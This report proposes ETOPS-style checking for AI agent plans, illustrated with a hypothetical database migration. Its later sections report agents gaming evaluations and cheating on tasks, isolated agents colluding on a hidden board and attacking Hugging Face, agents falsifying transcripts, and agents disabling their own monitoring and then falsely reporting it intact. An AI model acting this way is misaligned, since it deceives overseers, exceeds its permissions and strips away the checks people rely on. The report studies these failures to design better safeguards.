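An airline dispatcher checks a flight plan before the captain may follow it, and the check covers what happens if an engine fails in mid-ocean. In a similar arrangement for AI, one system would propose a plan, another party would check it, and an agent would carry out only the part the checker has approved.

The comparison between ETOPS and AI plan approval is this report's own, and no source cited here makes it. It is a proposal and does not describe how AI companies work today.

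### Separating the planner from the checker

The researcher Eric Drexler argued for this kind of separation in *The open agency model*. Some AI systems would generate competing plans, others would criticise them to help people choose, and others would carry out the chosen tasks within fixed schedules and budgets. Drexler had in mind projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, rather than tasks like driving a car, which need faster decisions. Plans would have to be explicit enough for other systems to follow, so a checker could read them too. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, points out that human institutions already run large projects this way and revise their plans as results come in.

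Commenters on the original proposal raised two good objections: a readable plan can still be deceptive, and a system can drift towards a bad outcome even if every part behaves well. A dispatcher's check partly avoids the problem of deception because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Keflavik is the same distance from the track whatever the planner's reason for choosing it. But the check works only if the agent does what the plan says and nothing else.

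*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) is more demanding. It calls for a quantitative guarantee built from a safety specification, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's actions, and a verifier that checks the predictions against the specification. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

ETOPS uses a very simple world model that assumes still air, one approved speed and a short list of failures. Regulators can check it by hand, and planners add detail, such as wind, where it matters most. A similarly simple model seems a more realistic starting point for AI plans than a model of everything an agent might affect, though it suits only tasks where a few quantities determine whether recovery is possible.

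### Why safety carries over from one stage to the next

Control engineers use a closely related method, the safety filter, for robots and drones. The filter sits between the machine and its ordinary controller, which may be a learned model, and intervenes when a command would leave no safe way out. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three versions, all of which rely on a backup manoeuvre that engineers have worked out in advance.

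The method defines a safe set, which contains every state that breaks no safety limit, and within it a smaller terminal safe set, where the backup manoeuvre can keep the machine indefinitely. A drone flying fast through clear air is in the safe set, and one parked on its pad is also in the terminal safe set. The filter accepts a segment of the plan only if the machine can follow it, switch to the backup manoeuvre and reach the terminal safe set within a fixed time, without breaking a safety limit on the way.

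Cherenson, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Autonomy Architectures for Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Under Budget Constraints*, prove by induction that safety then carries over from segment to segment:

1. The machine starts with an accepted segment and its backup manoeuvre. Together they lead to the terminal safe set, where the machine can stay.
2. The planner proposes a new segment. If it passes the check, the machine adopts it, and the new plan also leads to the terminal safe set.
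3. If the new segment fails, the machine keeps the old plan, which still leads there.
4. So a machine that had a safe plan before the decision has one after it. It had one at the start, and therefore always has one.

The checker only has to examine a plan up to the point where the machine enters the terminal safe set. *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) shows that a check over this limited period ensures safety for all later time. The set can also be small, because planning ahead enlarges the region from which the machine can reach it, according to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026). Similarly, one runway at Keflavik can serve as the alternate for flights over a wide stretch of the Atlantic.

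The proof covers only what the engineers included in their definition of safety. An agent could finish every stage in a recoverable state and still be working towards something its owner would have refused. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that steps can look acceptable individually and still add up to an outcome nobody would approve. ETOPS has the same limitation, because it ensures that the aircraft can land but not that it is going to the right city. Someone must therefore still approve the purpose of the whole plan.

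### An example: moving a database

In a hypothetical example, a company asks an AI agent to move 1,200 gigabytes (GB) of order records from an old system to a new one. The company can tolerate 60 minutes without its ordering service.

The agent works in stages. In each stage, it backs up a batch of records, moves it to the new system and checks the result. Between stages, each record is in one working system and customers notice nothing. If a stage fails partway, ordering stops until someone puts the moved records back on the old system.

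With its main tool, the agent needs 5 minutes to prepare and then restores 60 GB a minute. Without the tool, an engineer needs 10 minutes to prepare and then restores 10 GB a minute. Only the tool can finish a move, so if it breaks, the engineer has to undo the move.

### The fallback state

The rule would first require the planner to name a fallback, a safe state that the agent or its operators can still reach if they abandon the plan. For the database, the fallback is the state at the end of the last completed stage, when each record is in one working system or the other and no transfer is under way. Half the records may be on each system, but the company could leave them like that for weeks.

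A fallback must stay safe without further work from the agent. An aircraft parked at Shannon meets this condition, but a paused agent doesn't if half a batch is missing. Some jobs, such as balancing a power grid or controlling a patient's insulin pump, can't safely stop, so their fallback has to be another controller that keeps working. Engineers already build such systems. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the Simplex architecture, in which a simpler, verified controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is at risk.

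Actions that nobody can undo need a separate test. An agent can't take back a payment or an email to 50,000 customers, so a limit on recovery time can't apply. The checker should decide whether the result would be acceptable if everything after the action went wrong. A crew flying to an isolated island makes a similar decision at the point of no return.

A delay can make an action reversible. If the company keeps the old system for 30 days after the move, deleting it becomes a separate decision, made after a month's experience with the new one. A message that has to go out today can't be delayed this way, so a person should probably approve the message itself.

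### Recovery time with the main tool lost

The equivalent of a one-engine diversion time is the time it takes to recover without the agent's usual tool:

recovery time without the tool + margin ≤ tolerance

The company adds a 10-minute margin and compares three plans.

| Plan | Longest recovery with the tool | Longest recovery without it | With margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: four stages of 300 GB | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | Approve |
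| B: two stages of 600 GB | 15 minutes | 70 minutes | 80 minutes | Refuse |
| C: four stages of 300 GB, deleting each backup before checking the new copy | None after deletion | None after deletion | None | Refuse |

The checker rejects Plan B, which has half as many stages. The plan would easily pass if the tool always worked, but a broken tool is one of the most likely reasons for needing to restore the records. The planner could resubmit it with batches of up to 400 GB, the size that would take exactly 60 minutes including the margin. Plan C fails at any batch size because a bad copy would leave nothing to restore.

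The 60-minute limit is more like the limit on cargo fire suppression than the engine-based limit of 120 or 180 minutes, because it depends on how long the company can bear the failure, not how often agents fail. A company could therefore adopt this part of the rule without waiting for failure data on AI agents.

It is less clear which failures the rule should include. ETOPS planners calculate fuel for three failures, chosen after decades of flying. An AI agent could lose a tool, a password or its network connection, or it could corrupt the records without detecting the error. The rule's list of failures would probably be incomplete at first.

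Unlike a broken engine, an agent can also interfere with the recovery. OpenAI reports that a model working for long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system and work around them. The recovery must therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation. In the example, the agent should have no permission to change or delete backups, and the engineer should be able to restore them without the agent's help.

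### The worst point and the reserve

Plan A's worst point comes just before a stage ends, when the engineer would have to restore 300 GB. Halfway through the stage, recovery would take only 25 minutes. A checker that used the average recovery time would approve batches that are too large.

The basic safety filter checks a backup manoeuvre from a planned switching point and assumes that the machine still works as modelled. ETOPS goes further by assuming that something breaks at the worst moment. The rule for AI plans should do the same and apply the time limit at every point in a stage, for every failure on the list.

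A fallback can also be to finish the task instead of undoing it. If the engineer could finish a move by hand as quickly as reversing it, the worst point would be the middle of the batch, which is equivalent to the equal-time point between two airports. Plan B would then need at most 40 minutes, or 50 with the margin, and the checker could approve it.

Kim and colleagues found a related effect when they simulated a robot sharing a narrow corridor with a moving obstacle. One filter checked only whether the robot could retreat to a side pocket after its next tenth of a second of movement. It kept sending the robot back, and the robot never reached its goal. Another filter searched up to ten seconds ahead for a point from which the backup manoeuvre would work. With that filter, the robot reached its goal and followed its normal controller 87.5% of the time, compared with 55.3% under the first.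 The percentages are averages from only five trials, but they show how a rule that considers only an immediate retreat can block a safe plan.

Recovery uses resources besides time. Cherenson and colleagues let the checker track anything that runs down and can be renewed. In their simulation, a drone flies without satellite navigation, so its position estimate becomes less certain until it passes a landmark, and the filter keeps the error within a set limit. The database move needs free storage and an engineer on duty. If the engineer leaves at 18:00, every stage should finish by 17:10 to leave time for the 40 minutes of work and the 10-minute margin.

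A stage can keep enough in reserve for its own recovery and still use up what later stages need. The mission-level framework for driving therefore checks whether a command leaves the rest of the journey feasible, including its remaining checkpoints and budget. A checker could do the same for the database by confirming, before the first batch moves, that all four will have enough storage.

### Checking the fallback before each stage

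Cherenson and colleagues assume that a refuge, once found, stays available. Airports don't always stay available, as the fog at Mildura and the closure of Russian airspace showed. If a refuge closes, step 3 of the proof fails, because the old plan no longer leads anywhere safe.

The checker should therefore test the fallback again before each stage, as airlines recheck their alternates before the ETOPS entry point. Suppose another team's use of the storage system has slowed manual restores from 10 GB a minute to 6. The next 300 GB batch would take 60 minutes to restore, or 70 with the margin, so the checker would refuse it. The agent could move up to 240 GB or wait. Waiting is much easier for the agent than for an aircraft, because the database can stay between stages, while an aircraft keeps burning fuel. A backup could still fail during a stage, just as an alternate can close after the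 entry point.

The test also has to distinguish a good backup from a bad one. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit on what any checker can do with poor evidence. If two situations look similar but need different decisions:

wrong approvals + missed safe approvals + difference in the evidence ≥ 1

The first two terms are rates, and the last measures how much the evidence differs between the two cases, from 0 when it is identical to 1 when it never overlaps. Suppose the checker looks only at a list of backup files, which differs by 0.1 between good and corrupted backups. If it wrongly approves no more than 5% of corrupted backups, it must reject at least 85% of good ones. A stricter threshold can't solve this, but a trial restoration of some of the records could provide better evidence.

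Someone must also reserve the fallback. If five agents all rely on one engineer, each plan may pass the time test even though the engineer can restore only one database at a time. The alternate-airport rules have the same weakness. East Midlands, for example, had no room for the Boeing 787 whose crew had planned on using it. A company can fix this more easily than an airline can, by assigning the engineer to one stage at a time.

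### How many attempts should the planner get?

A dispatcher can try twenty tracks without making an unsafe one any more likely to pass, because the distance test always gives the same result for the same track. A checker that relies on an AI's judgement may make random mistakes, which a planner can exploit by trying again.

Wan and colleagues calculate the effect for a checker that wrongly approves 5% of unsafe plans. If its mistakes are independent and the planner offers only unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is:

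1 − 0.95^k

Here k is the number of attempts. The chance is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. It stays at 5% if the checker makes exactly the same mistake every time, but it isn't safe to assume that.

This is a serious problem for Drexler's model, which generates many plans and discards most of them. An unsafe plan can get through by chance even if the planner is honest. Using several critics helps only if they don't miss the same flaws.

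Wan and colleagues propose solving this by certifying a set of actions instead of testing each proposal separately. The checker first establishes which actions are safe in the current state, and the agent may then choose any of them. In the example, the checker could measure the restore speed and allow any batch of up to 400 GB with a protected backup. It would reject every proposal for a 600 GB batch, even if the agent made a thousand of them. The main remaining risk is that the measured speed is wrong.

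Under this arrangement, the agent must have no way to act outside the approved set, and any attempt to do so triggers the fallback. Wan and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds even if the planner is replaced with a hostile one. They limit the total risk by adding the checker's error rate for every stage to the risk that the fallback or the original safety analysis fails. If the checker's error rate is 0.1% per stage and the other risks total 0.5%, the limit is 0.9% for four stages. For 1,000 stages it exceeds 100% and there is no guarantee, so longer plans need a much more accurate checker.

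### Approving the model and the organisation

If the checker works with any planner, approving the AI model may seem unnecessary. Wan and colleagues say that a sound checker lets developers update or replace the model without repeating the safety argument. That would be useful because developers change models far more often than manufacturers change engines.

ETOPS still requires reliable engines, because diversions carry their own risks. Suppose one database restoration in 100 fails. A model that needs one restoration a year would cause a failed recovery about once a century, while a model that needs 50 would cause one every two years. The checker might correctly approve every stage in both cases, so there is good reason to approve the model separately and to review that approval when the model changes.

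The organisation would need its own approval for a given recovery time. It should have to show that its engineers can restore the database without the agent, that they have practised doing so, and that the agent cannot reach the backups. The lower limit should apply, as with an aircraft and an airline.

Developers have begun to propose something similar for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, so they address both the model and the organisation. OpenAI describes full safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, as an aspiration, and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation's would be hard.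 The guidelines also apply to training, while ETOPS is closer to approving each job a trained model does.

### Is a halt a fallback?

In 2026 OpenAI described several ways to stop its models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out layers of protection that include sandboxes for models in research and close monitoring of those that staff use. *Control Room* describes a central system connected to every research workload that runs a model, including agents in training and evaluation. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it fails itself.

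For much of this research, a halt is probably close to a complete fallback. Stopping an evaluation wastes some computing time, but staff can usually run it again. The same is true of halting the database agent between stages. Halting it halfway through a batch, however, is more like shutting down a burning engine, which may be essential, but the crew still has to land the aircraft. The halt may also remove the engineer's main tool, so the engineer has to restore the records by hand.

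The 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, but the company's 60 minutes start when ordering stops. Suppose it takes 15 minutes to notice the problem and decide to intervene. With 35 seconds to halt the agent and 40 minutes to restore ordering, the outage would last about 56 minutes. If noticing and deciding took 20 minutes, the company would exceed its limit. Detecting the problem sooner or moving smaller batches would help more than halting the agent instantly, which would save only about half a minute.

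OpenAI also uses a monitor that reviews everything a long-running model has done and can pause the session. The user can examine the work and let the model continue if the pause was a false alarm. OpenAI recommends starting with limited access so that it can pause or roll back a deployment when problems appear. Withdrawing a model doesn't repair the database it was working on, so the company still needs a way to restore its records.

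The rule would have to specify when the agent must stop at once and when it should finish the current stage first. If the agent is deleting the wrong records, it should stop at once, because any delay loses more of them. If someone has questioned whether the move is worth the cost, finishing the batch is safer than stopping in the middle. The hardest case is an agent that may be working against its owner, because letting it finish gives it more time to do harm. An immediate halt seems better in that case, provided the company has kept the batches small enough to restore by hand.

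A central halt can also require many recoveries at once. If a control system failed and stopped 100 agents mid-task, the company might have only a few engineers to do 100 restorations. Stopping the agents may still be right, but the fallback plans would all have failed for the same reason.

Restarting has its own risks. OpenAI describes an outage in which a protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling that assigns computing capacity to its models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the circuit breaker was released, all the changes ran at once and took several of the systems that run the models out of service. The disruption lasted about 30 minutes.

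A rule for AI plans should therefore specify that a halt cancels the approval for any remaining stages. Before the agent restarts, someone should clear its queued actions and check the actual state of the database, including any records the engineer has restored since the halt.

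## Is there reliability data that could justify relaxing such a rule for AI?

Regulators let twin-engine aircraft fly farther from airports as engine shutdowns became rarer. A company could likewise let an AI agent take bigger steps between fallbacks if the agent rarely had serious failures. In the database example, the checker rejected Plan B because a manual recovery near the end of a stage would exceed the company's 60-minute limit. Suppose the agent spends five hours in those parts of the plan. If agents have a serious failure once in 10,000 hours, the chance of an overlong outage is about 1 in 2,000, which the company might accept to save two stages. At one failure in 100 hours, the chance is about 1 in 20, which it probably wouldn't accept.

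The decision therefore depends on a failure rate. Benchmarks, studies of repeated runs and incident reports are all relevant to that rate, but they mostly measure other things.

### A candidate for the shutdown rate

The closest match to the in-flight shutdown rate would be serious failures per 1,000 hours of agent work. A failure could count as serious if someone has to abandon the agent's work and recover, or if the agent exceeds its permissions in a way that could do lasting damage. It would count even if the recovery went well, just as an engine shutdown counts even if the aircraft lands safely.

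A failure rate per hour of agent work is useful only if people agree on what counts as a failure, know how many hours the agents worked, keep using the same model long enough to gather data, and report every failure.

It is harder to agree on what counts as an incident for AI agents than for engines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and scores each case for overreach and deception. Both scores depend on what the agent knew and what its user had allowed, so two careful reviewers could disagree. A company can make this easier by writing the permissions into software. The software then records an attempt to delete a protected backup, for example, so reviewers don't have to guess what the agent intended.

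Failures per hour is also a less natural measure for agents than for engines. If an agent works twice as fast with the same chance of a mistake in each action, its hourly failure rate doubles. A rate per 1,000 deletions or payments may be fairer, since those are the actions that can do damage.

Public incident counts often have no usable denominator. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study that found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour in more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X. That is about one in 258, but people tend to share a transcript because something odd happened, and the figure leaves out the ordinary sessions that nobody posted.

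### Who reports the failures?

A US airline must report an engine shutdown to the FAA within 96 hours. Fortune (2026) reports that no US legislation requires OpenAI to disclose incidents in which its agents misbehave. The EU's AI Act gives providers of the general-purpose models it considers riskiest 15 days to report a serious incident, or two days for the most severe.

Voluntary disclosure has missed important cases. In September 2026, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company had considered it similar to cases it had already shared, and said there was no clear standard yet for reporting such behaviour, in a statement carried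 by Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.

OpenAI then set up a disclosure framework, and Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) covered the first six reports under it. Early reports can also be incomplete. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, both companies later said that incidents had gone further than the companies first reported.

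A rate calculated from disclosed incidents is therefore a minimum, and it would make the most open developer look the least safe. It could also rise because reporting improved. The individual reports are still valuable, just as engineers learn more from investigating each engine shutdown than from the 12-month average. METR has asked for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes and check whether the planned fixes address them, according to The Decoder.

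### What the task-length measurements show

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs for the task. At the 80% horizon, the model should succeed 80% of the time. METR runs each model six times on each of its software tasks and fits a curve to the results.

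The length of the tasks AI models can complete, their time horizon, has grown very quickly. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that in August 2025 GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal does not give the success rate, but METR's headline figure is normally for 50%.

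Both horizons are measured at success rates far below the reliability that aviation demands of an engine. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures gives a rough idea of the gap. The last column assumes a curve of the same shape for a model with a 40-hour horizon.

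| Chance of success | GPT-5 | Model with a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 40 hours |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 7 hours 18 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2 seconds | 30 seconds |

The bottom two rows are only an illustration. METR (2026) cautions that even the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one, because both come from the same simple curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute ones. A smooth curve could therefore be badly wrong for short tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the doubling time robust, but calculated that systematic errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

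Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how agents perform in the company's own research. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80% success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. Naam is arguing against forecasts of fast AI progress and compares estimates rather than METR's direct measurements, but the gap is so large that even considerable error would not eliminate it.

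In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two strongest public ones, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

### Why a failed task is not a serious failure

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks that would take a person four hours. It would fail 50 of every 250 tasks, which represent 1,000 hours of human work. Aviation's limit for 180-minute diversions is 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, so the agent's failure rate appears to be 2,500 times that limit.

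But most failed tasks do no harm. For example, an agent writes a program that doesn't work, a test catches it, and someone tries again. If only one failed task in 2,500 did serious damage, the rate of serious failures from those tasks would be exactly 0.02. We can't tell from METR's horizon whether the real share is one in 2,500 or one in 25, and those figures lead to opposite decisions about Plan B.

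An agent can also do harm while completing its task. It might migrate every record correctly but delete another team's files to make room. METR could not settle on a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 if cheating counts as success. However a capability measure handles the cheating, a safety rate should count it.

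### Studies of repeated runs

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide data closer to what a regulator would want in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, running each task five times. One benchmark had 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and the other had 26 simulated customer service requests to an airline.

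They scored the consistency of results on each task as:

(2 × p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low even for the newest models. Agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, and most of the gain was on the customer service tasks.

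The study did find progress on safety. The newest models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% could still score well on average.

This is good evidence for comparing models, but the sample is far too small to establish a low failure rate. The customer service benchmark gives 130 ordinary runs per model. Even if none of them had a serious violation, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about one run in 43. Five attempts at the same request are also less informative than five different requests. Another AI model judged the violations, which adds errors, and the study does not include the strongest models of late 2026.

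### A new version every ten weeks

An engine type can stay in service for decades. METR published its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (2026) on 9 June, its assessment of Mythos 5.1 (2026) twelve weeks later, and its assessment of Mythos 5.2 (2026) ten weeks after that. A company that wanted a reliability record for each version would have about ten weeks to collect it.

Agents run in large numbers, so they could collect this much data more easily than airlines could. The table uses the earlier sample-size calculation, in which about 3 ÷ r hours without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than r per hour.

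| Serious failures per 1,000 hours | Hours without a failure needed | Agents working non-stop for ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 150,000 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 3 million | 1,800 |
| 0.000001 (one in a billion hours) | 3 billion | 1.8 million |

A developer running 1,000 agents would accumulate 250,000 hours in ten and a half days, while an airline with ten twin-engine aircraft would need almost three and a half years. The number of hours is therefore not the obstacle to demonstrating moderately low failure rates.

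The quality of those hours is a bigger problem. If reviewers notice only one serious failure in five, 150,000 apparently clean hours support a rate of 0.1 rather than 0.02. In a large fleet, the reviewer will often be another AI model. A fleet could also complete 150,000 one-hour jobs without revealing a fault that appears only after an agent has worked for two days. EASA has the same concern about fleet totals for engines.

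The company also has to collect the record soon enough to use it. If that takes the full ten weeks, the company can relax the rule just as the next version replaces the one it tested. With twice as many agents, it could collect the record in five weeks and have five left to use it.

### Can the old record count for the new version?

EASA asks for half as many engine-hours when a new engine derives from one it has already approved for ETOPS. This reduction depends on engineers knowing which parts have changed. A new AI model may come from further training that changes its behaviour in ways nobody can list, so a similar name is weak evidence of similar behaviour. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Such a gain in ability may remove old mistakes, but it also lets an agent do things its predecessor could not.

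A company also can't assume that a newer model is at least as reliable as an older one. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On the general tasks, some of the most recent models were worse than earlier ones at distinguishing their own successes from their failures.

It seems reasonable to count the old record fully when the model is unchanged and the company has only, say, moved it to faster computers. After new training, the company could still use the old record to choose tests, because it can try the new version on every case where the old one failed. The hours the old version ran without failure should count for little until the two versions have behaved alike on a large set of the company's own tasks.

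Evidence about the fallback carries over much better from one model to another. An engineer restores the database at 10 GB a minute whichever model was moving it. If 99 of the engineer's 100 practice restorations took at most five minutes longer than planned, the company could justify cutting the margin from ten minutes to five, which would raise the largest permitted batch from 400 GB to 450. This is like an airline setting its contingency fuel from past flights, and the company doesn't need to know how often the agent fails.

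### Could testing before release replace a record?

An AI developer can cheaply copy parts of the test programme that Boeing used in place of a service record for the 777. It can give an agent a replica of the database, break the main tool just before a stage ends, and repeat the test thousands of times without putting customers at risk. It can also keep a small group of agents well ahead of the rest in hours worked, as Boeing did with its test engine.

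The outside assessments of the Mythos models were much smaller than Boeing's programme and had a different purpose, which was to judge how far the models could automate AI research. METR had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, along with benchmark scores and answers from Anthropic. It tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. This also matters for safety testing, because testers can hardly rule out damage they don't know a model can do.

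Boeing also had data on how soon new types of failure tend to appear. A developer would need comparable data for AI agents before it could say whether it had tested them for long enough.

The deeper difficulty is that an agent, unlike an engine on a test stand, can respond to the test itself, for instance by trying to work out how it will be scored. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026.

### When isolated agents act together

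OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation scored them. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

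This makes the failure rate hard even to define. Suppose the agents in an evaluation had worked a million hours in total. If the attack counts as one failure, the rate is 0.001 per 1,000 hours. If each participating agent counts as a failure, the rate is 0.7. The engine shutdown rate has a similar problem, because it doesn't distinguish double failures from separate ones.

The incident also weakens the argument that running many agents will quickly produce a good record. If agents can influence one another, 1,000 agents working for 150 hours each may be closer to one 150-hour test of a group than to 150,000 separate hours.

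Even the records of agent failures may be unreliable. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though always on a small scale. Airlines calculate engine shutdown rates from logs that the engines can't alter, and a company counting agent failures would need records that are protected from its agents in the same way.

### Models that make the same mistakes

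Two models trained on similar material can misread an instruction in the same way, even if they never communicate. If one plans and the other checks, the checker will approve mistakes that come from a misreading they share.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

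All 15 models were wrong together on 1.6% of questions. If each had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, all 15 would have been wrong together on only 0.003%. Part of the overlap arises because some questions are harder than others, but every checker could likewise be wrong about a difficult plan.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture.

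Suppose a planner proposes an unsafe plan once in 100 attempts, and a checker misses 5% of unsafe plans. If their errors are independent, one plan in 2,000 is unsafe and gets through. If the checker instead shares the planner's blind spot on half of the unsafe plans, so that it misses all of that half and 5% of the rest, the figure is about one in 190.

Using models from different developers for planning and checking should help, but probably less than the number of models suggests, since the most accurate ones tend to converge. Checking whether models agree is no substitute either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an error and apply it consistently, there is no contradiction to find.

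Letting any checker veto a plan would catch more mistakes than a majority vote, since at least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but it would also reject many more good plans. For the database, a better second check would involve no language model, such as measuring the restore speed and doing the arithmetic.

### An agent that disables its own safeguard

Unlike a failing engine, which can't close the runway at Keflavik, an AI agent with the wrong permissions can remove its own fallback. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents weakened the systems that monitored them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One was moving a program to a new form, a job similar to the database migration,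 and afterwards falsely told the user that it had left the monitoring in place.

OpenAI said this might be a harmless kind of over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. Whether that is the reason matters little to a company that has lost its safeguard. The same cause produces both the failure and the loss of protection, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk, as it does for failures of two engines serviced by the same mechanic.

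Fallbacks that the agent can't alter are the best answer to this. If the agent has no permission to change the backups or the monitoring, it no longer matters much why it would want to. OpenAI says it is making monitoring harder for models to disable. But the agents in the July evaluation were also supposed to be isolated, so OpenAI should have people try to break these protections before relying on them. It should also confirm that the monitoring is running without relying on the agent's word.

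### Do developers' policies use a failure rate?

In 2025, the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind relied on capability thresholds. Each company listed dangerous capabilities a model might develop, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon, and promised stronger safeguards once a model had them. OpenAI had two levels, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm easier and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. None of the three policies adjusted its requirements according to measured failures per hour of use. The companies have since revised their policies.

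ETOPS allows longer diversion times for more reliable engines, whereas capability thresholds impose stricter requirements on more capable models. Both approaches make sense. A capability threshold applies before any failure has occurred, and nobody should wait for a history of failures before guarding against a biological weapon. But it doesn't help a company decide how large a batch of records to trust to an agent that is already in use.

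Two proposals come closer to the aviation method. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for repeated tests, with passing thresholds fixed in advance so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results. The reports would cover how often errors happen, how severe they are, how often recovery succeeds and how long the agent takes to reach safety. The last two matter most for the database rule, and a company can start measuring them in its own recovery drills.
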